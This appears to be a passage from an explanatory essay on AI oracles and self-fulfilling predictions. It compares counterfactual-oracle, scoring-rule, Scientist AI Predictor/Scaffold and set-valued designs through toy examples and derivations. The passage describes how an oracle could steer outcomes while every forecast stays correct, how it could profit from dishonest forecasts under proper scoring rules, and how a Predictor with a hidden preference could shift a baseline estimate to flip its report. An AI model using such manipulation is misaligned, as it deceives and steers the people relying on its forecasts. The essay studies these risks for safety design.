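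Holtman distinguishes between a model used as a theory, which is wrong if observations contradict it, and a model used as a specification, which defines what a system should do. If observations contradict a specification, the system has misbehaved. The planning world is a specification, so it doesn't matter that people will in fact read the answer. But designers copy most of it from the learned model, and that part is still a theory that could be wrong.

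Armstrong arrived at a similar design while simplifying his own. An oracle with a causal model of the world can choose the answer that best fits the outcome on the assumption that an erasure happens, even if nobody tells it when one has. He then extended this to systems that act. Let $b$ stand for a route of influence that designers want to rule out, and let $\hat a$ be a harmless default action. The system chooses the action $a$ that maximises

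$$\sum_{\beta} P(b=\beta \mid \hat a)\;\mathbb{E}\big[S(F,a) \mid b=\beta,\, a\big].$$

Suppose a system waters farmland and publishes a harvest forecast. The route $b$ is how farmers react to the forecast, and the default is a blank page. The system gets credit for crops that its water produces, but it reasons as if farmers had seen the blank page. Armstrong's formula requires every reaction possible after a blank page to be possible after any forecast. If every published forecast made all farmers change their crops, the second factor would describe a case that never occurs.

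In a planning world, an episode lasts only as long as the simulation takes to run. A question about reoffending over eight years needn't take longer than one about next month's share price, and no government has to keep a promise for eight years. Alice still has to fix the scoring date, because it affects the forecast in a simulation too. She no longer has to use a blood marker at one year as a substitute for survival at five, since the model can simulate five years and count the survivors. But if the model learned from older drugs how markers relate to survival, it will make the same mistake the judge would have made.

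Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, explain why the rule against several oracles is harder to satisfy than it seems, even though designers can freely silence every oracle in the planning world. If only Alice's oracle is missing, people in the planning world still want an answer and will build another oracle. If each oracle assumes only its own absence, the oracles can still arrive at a self-confirming prediction together, as rival owners' oracles do. Removing all oracles makes the planning world very unlike the real one. That world might still produce good research on AI safety, but it wouldn't produce good policies for delaying advanced AI. It is also unclear which forecasting programs would count as oracles.

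Hudson and Treutlein suggest replacing the oracle with a simple one that always gives the same answer. In the toy economy, if the replacement announces a profit of 5, the company that would have made 6 makes $4.2 + 3 = 7.2$. That is the only correct forecast for this planning world, so the oracle cannot choose among several. But the designers have to pick the 5 without any influence from the oracle.

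### What the model has to get right

After a real erasure, the judge can check a forecast against the company's accounts, but nobody can observe the outcome in a planning world. Hudson and Treutlein warn that training may therefore favour an imaginary world that is easy to predict over an accurate one.

Historical data can't show whether a system predicts the unread world or the effects of its own announcement, because no past outcome depended on an answer from the new oracle. The two predictions diverge only when people start to read the answers. In the toy economy, the first is then 6 and the second is 10.5.

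Asking about an imaginary world also doesn't stop a system from caring about the real one. Hudson and Treutlein compare such a system to a person who is asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman and may choose the answer that impresses their friends. An oracle would be safer if it didn't know people would read its answers, but that knowledge is hard to remove because the oracle could infer it just from the fact that machines can make predictions. Even an oracle with no concept of itself might believe that some machine's forecasts always come true. If it keeps revising its picture of the future until that machine's forecast matches the outcome, it will end up with a self-confirming prediction.

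Users could use a few real erasures to check the model rather than to train the oracle. This proposal and its figures are not from the sources. If profits vary with a standard deviation of 1, about 16 hidden forecasts are enough to detect a model that is consistently wrong by 0.5, at two standard errors. With monthly episodes the check takes 16 months, far less than training on real erasures would. However, it covers only the kind of question that users erase, and it would provide little evidence about a prediction for eight years ahead.

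### Scoring the answer that people read

Because the unread world is hard to compute, a designer might prefer to score announced answers and look for a formula that rewards honest ones most. Caspar Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein, Emery Cooper and Rubi Hudson proved that no strictly proper scoring rule does this in general. For each rule, people could react to forecasts in a way that means a dishonest forecast gets the highest score.

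A short derivation, which is not their proof, shows why. Let $r(o)$ be the true probability of an event after the oracle announces $o$. With a smooth $g$, the expected score and its slope are

$$G(o) = g(o) + \big(r(o)-o\big)g'(o), \qquad G'(o) = r'(o)\,g'(o) + \big(r(o)-o\big)g''(o).$$

An honest answer satisfies $r(o)=o$, so the slope there is $r'(o)\,g'(o)$. Unless this is zero, the oracle can get more reward by announcing something slightly higher or lower. A strictly convex $g$ has zero slope at no more than one point, so under any such rule the oracle would abandon some honest answers.

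Suppose that an event has probability $r(o) = 0.3 + 0.5o$ when the oracle announces probability $o$. The only honest forecast is 60%. Under squared error the expected penalty is $0.3 - 0.1o$, so the oracle announces 100%, although the true probability is then 80%. Its expected penalty is 0.20 instead of the 0.24 for an honest forecast, because the event has become more predictable. If the announcement has half as much influence, with $r(o) = 0.45 + 0.25o$, the honest forecast is still 60%, but the oracle announces 65%, and the true probability is then about 61%.

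Oesterheld and his co-authors also found that designers can tune a scoring rule to bring the best forecast close to an honest one. The formula for $G'$ suggests how, since the gap between the announcement and the truth at the best forecast is $r'(o)\,g'(o)/g''(o)$. With $g(o)=e^{10o}$, the gap is a tenth of $r'(o)$, so in the second example the oracle would announce 63.3% when the truth is 60.8%.

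The tuning causes a problem when several forecasts are honest. An honest forecast of probability $p$ earns $g(p)$, which under this rule is about 8,100 for 90% and under 3 for 10%. For the founder whose startup can make either forecast come true, the oracle would announce 90%. If the designer had used $e^{-10o}$ instead, it would announce 10% and ruin her. A rule that rewarded every honest forecast equally would need a flat $g$, which isn't strictly convex. Scoring the oracle on accuracy doesn't settle which honest forecast it gives, so Hudson and Treutlein look for an oracle that ignores the consequences of its answer.

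### Predictors without goals

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much an oracle could do with such a choice. A number moves one step left or right each turn. The chance of a step to the right equals the probability the oracle announces, provided this is between 25% and 75%, so every forecast in that range is correct. Over 100 turns, the number moves an average of 50 places to the right if the oracle always announces 75%, and 50 to the left if it always announces 25%. The oracle could therefore steer the number wherever it chose while all its forecasts remained correct.

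*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* introduced the Scientist AI in 2025 as a system meant to understand the world without having goals in it. The paper conceded that even a purely predictive AI might in effect be free to choose among self-fulfilling prophecies. Bengio and colleagues now divide the system into a Predictor, which estimates how likely a statement is given a fixed collection of data, and a Scaffold, the ordinary code around it that determines what to announce.

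The Predictor treats an announcement as an intervention, something set from outside and not a clue about the past. An announced probability $q$ for a statement $y$, given background information $x$, should satisfy

$$q = Q\big(y \mid x,\ \mathrm{do}(\text{announce } q)\big),$$

where $Q$ is the Predictor's estimate and "do" marks the intervention. In other words, the Predictor should still agree with the number after allowing for the effect of announcing it. If several numbers qualify, the Scaffold chooses by written criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted risk of harm. If none does, it can announce the one that comes closest.

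This design has no episodes of Armstrong's kind. Events after people read a forecast can be used only in a later training run, as ordinary data, so readers' reactions never reward the Predictor that wrote that forecast. Armstrong's design also prevents this, by fixing the reward before Alice reads. To learn how announcements affect people, developers can stage small situations in which a forecast changes the outcome and include the results in the data.

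A judge also does not have to record an outcome by a deadline. The training data present most texts as claims that somebody made, and the Predictor estimates separately whether each claim is true. Alice could therefore ask for a company's actual profit rather than the figure its accountants will publish. But if the data contain only published figures, there is no direct check on the answer. Bengio and colleagues accept that developers need to test whether the Predictor interprets such questions as intended.

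A second safeguard compares the predicted risk of harm if the Scaffold announces an answer with the risk if it stays silent. The design therefore still uses the unread world as the baseline for every release. If the risk is 1% with silence and 2% with the announcement, the log-odds of harm rise by 0.70, and the Scaffold withholds the answer if that increase reaches its limit. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that many small increases could still add up. For example, no single forecast of 75% in the game above looks dangerous.

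Their main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous systems among randomly initialised Predictors with similar training losses, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the factor by which training might increase that share. The proof is simple algebra if one assumes that such a factor exists, so the argument depends on whether both numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor that has to misjudge 10,000 chatbot messages before it causes a disaster. If each mistake independently had a 1% chance, the chance of making all of them would be $10^{-20000}$. They call this illustrative, and it is a weak guide because mistakes in machine learning tend to have common causes. A Predictor that judged any message in a soothing tone to be safe could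 get all 10,000 wrong through that one flaw. The theorem covers only one Predictor, and the paper leaves several interacting ones to future work.

### Answering with a set

Heitzig accepts the split between Predictor and Scaffold but wants to remove the Scaffold's choice as well. He also rejects the counterfactual question. Anyone who reads the answer knows that the assumption "nobody reads this" is false, so in his view the answer describes the wrong world. He would have the oracle predict what happens after people read its answer, and report a set of probabilities when giving a single number would require a choice.

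Let $r(C)$ be the probability of the event if the oracle reports the set $C$, and let $r(\varnothing)$ be the probability if it declines to answer. The obvious requirement is that $r(C)$ should lie in $C$, but this doesn't pick out one set. For the founder, {10%} and {90%} both qualify and have no number in common, while the useless answer "between 0 and 100%" always qualifies. Heitzig asks for more. Readers may narrow the set down to any part of it and act on that part, so he requires

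$$C = \{\, r(C') : C' \subseteq C \,\}.$$

Every way of narrowing the answer must lead to a probability in it, and every probability in the answer must arise this way.

To find such a set, write $\Phi(C)$ for the right-hand side. Enlarging $C$ adds subsets and removes none, so $\Phi(C)$ never loses elements. The sets of probabilities, ordered by inclusion, form a complete lattice: any collection of them has a largest set contained in all of them (their intersection) and a smallest set containing them all (their union). By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, $\Phi$ therefore has a smallest fixed point, a set with $\Phi(C)=C$ that lies inside every other such set.

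Let $L$ be the intersection of all sets $C$ with $\Phi(C) \subseteq C$. For each such $C$, $\Phi(L) \subseteq \Phi(C) \subseteq C$, so $\Phi(L) \subseteq L$. Applying $\Phi$ again gives $\Phi(\Phi(L)) \subseteq \Phi(L)$, so $\Phi(L)$ is one of the sets $C$, and $L \subseteq \Phi(L)$. Hence $\Phi(L) = L$, and $L$ is the smallest fixed point. It can't be empty, because $r(\varnothing)$ belongs to every fixed point. If announcements have no effect, $L$ contains only the ordinary forecast.

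A simplified, invented startup illustrates the procedure. If the oracle is silent, the startup has a 40% chance of success. If the oracle issues a report, investors look at the lowest number in it. If that number is below 50%, they leave and the chance of success falls to 10%. Otherwise, they stay and the chance rises to 90%.

1. Start with the empty set. Silence leads to 40%, so the answer must contain 40%.
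2. A reader who acts on 40% brings about 10%, so the answer must contain 10% too.
3. Acting on 10%, on 40% or on both leads to 10%, and silence leads to 40%. Nothing new appears, and the oracle reports {10%, 40%}.

The table applies the same procedure to other cases. The engineers in the earlier dam example act on the highest risk in the report, and the company's answer has to be a range with no gaps.

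| Case | Result if the oracle is silent | Single answers that confirm themselves | Smallest set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup | 40% | 10%, 90% | {10%, 40%} |
| Startup with a better start | 60% | 10%, 90% | {60%, 90%} |
| Dam | 90% | none | {2%, 90%} |
| Company in the toy economy | 6 | 10.5 | 6 to 10.5 |

For the dam, the set gives engineers the two risks they need to know, with and without repairs. For the company, the range runs from the profit if nobody reads the forecast to the profit that would come true if it were forecast. Heitzig proves that ranges run between these two values in general if the reaction to a single forecast is continuous and never falls as the forecast rises, and if the reaction to a range always lies within the reactions to the individual values in it.

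The company example also shows why Heitzig needs closed sets, which contain the limits of their sequences. If readers act on the highest number, the procedure's results rise from 6 towards 10.5 without reaching it, as the forecasts did with each extra backup oracle. But readers who act on the whole collection bring about 10.5, so the answer has to include it. For practical use, Heitzig rounds answers outwards to a finite family of shapes, so that the search must stop. For a single probability, a precision setting of 300 keeps the rounding error within 0.01. Each step may still require checking every subset, and a set of 20 numbers has more than a million subsets.

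The smallest set needn't include every self-confirming answer, as the startup shows, so Heitzig offers a second rule that reports the smallest set containing the silent baseline and all the self-confirming answers. In his own, more detailed version of the startup, uncertainty pulls the founder's prospects towards 40%. The first rule gives a continuous range from 10% to about 26% with scattered points up to 40%, and the second gives 10% to 90%.

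Both rules deprive the oracle of a choice, but they affect the founder differently. Heitzig's formula gives her about a 41% chance of success after the wide report and about 22% after the narrow one, though he doesn't calculate the second figure himself. Whoever picks the rule still chooses between futures for her, but does so in advance and in public. Heitzig leaves open which rule is better.

The oracle could also regain some influence through the model. In the simplified startup example, changing the silent baseline (the chance of success when nobody gets an answer) from 40% to 60% replaces {10%, 40%} with {60%, 90%}. A Predictor with a hidden preference would only have to shift that estimate across the 50% line to cause this switch. A counterfactual oracle forecasts the same baseline, so Heitzig's method also needs the unread world as its starting point.

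It also needs much more than this, because the search uses the reaction to every set it considers. Heitzig would train a network to predict these reactions and score it on what happens after each real report, without letting the search influence the training. Scoring would again require waiting for outcomes, and people would be acting on the answer in the meantime. The model would also have to include other oracles' reports as part of the reaction. Outcomes can be observed only for the set that the oracle actually reports, so the predicted reactions to all the other sets remain untested. Heitzig lists this problem among his open questions.
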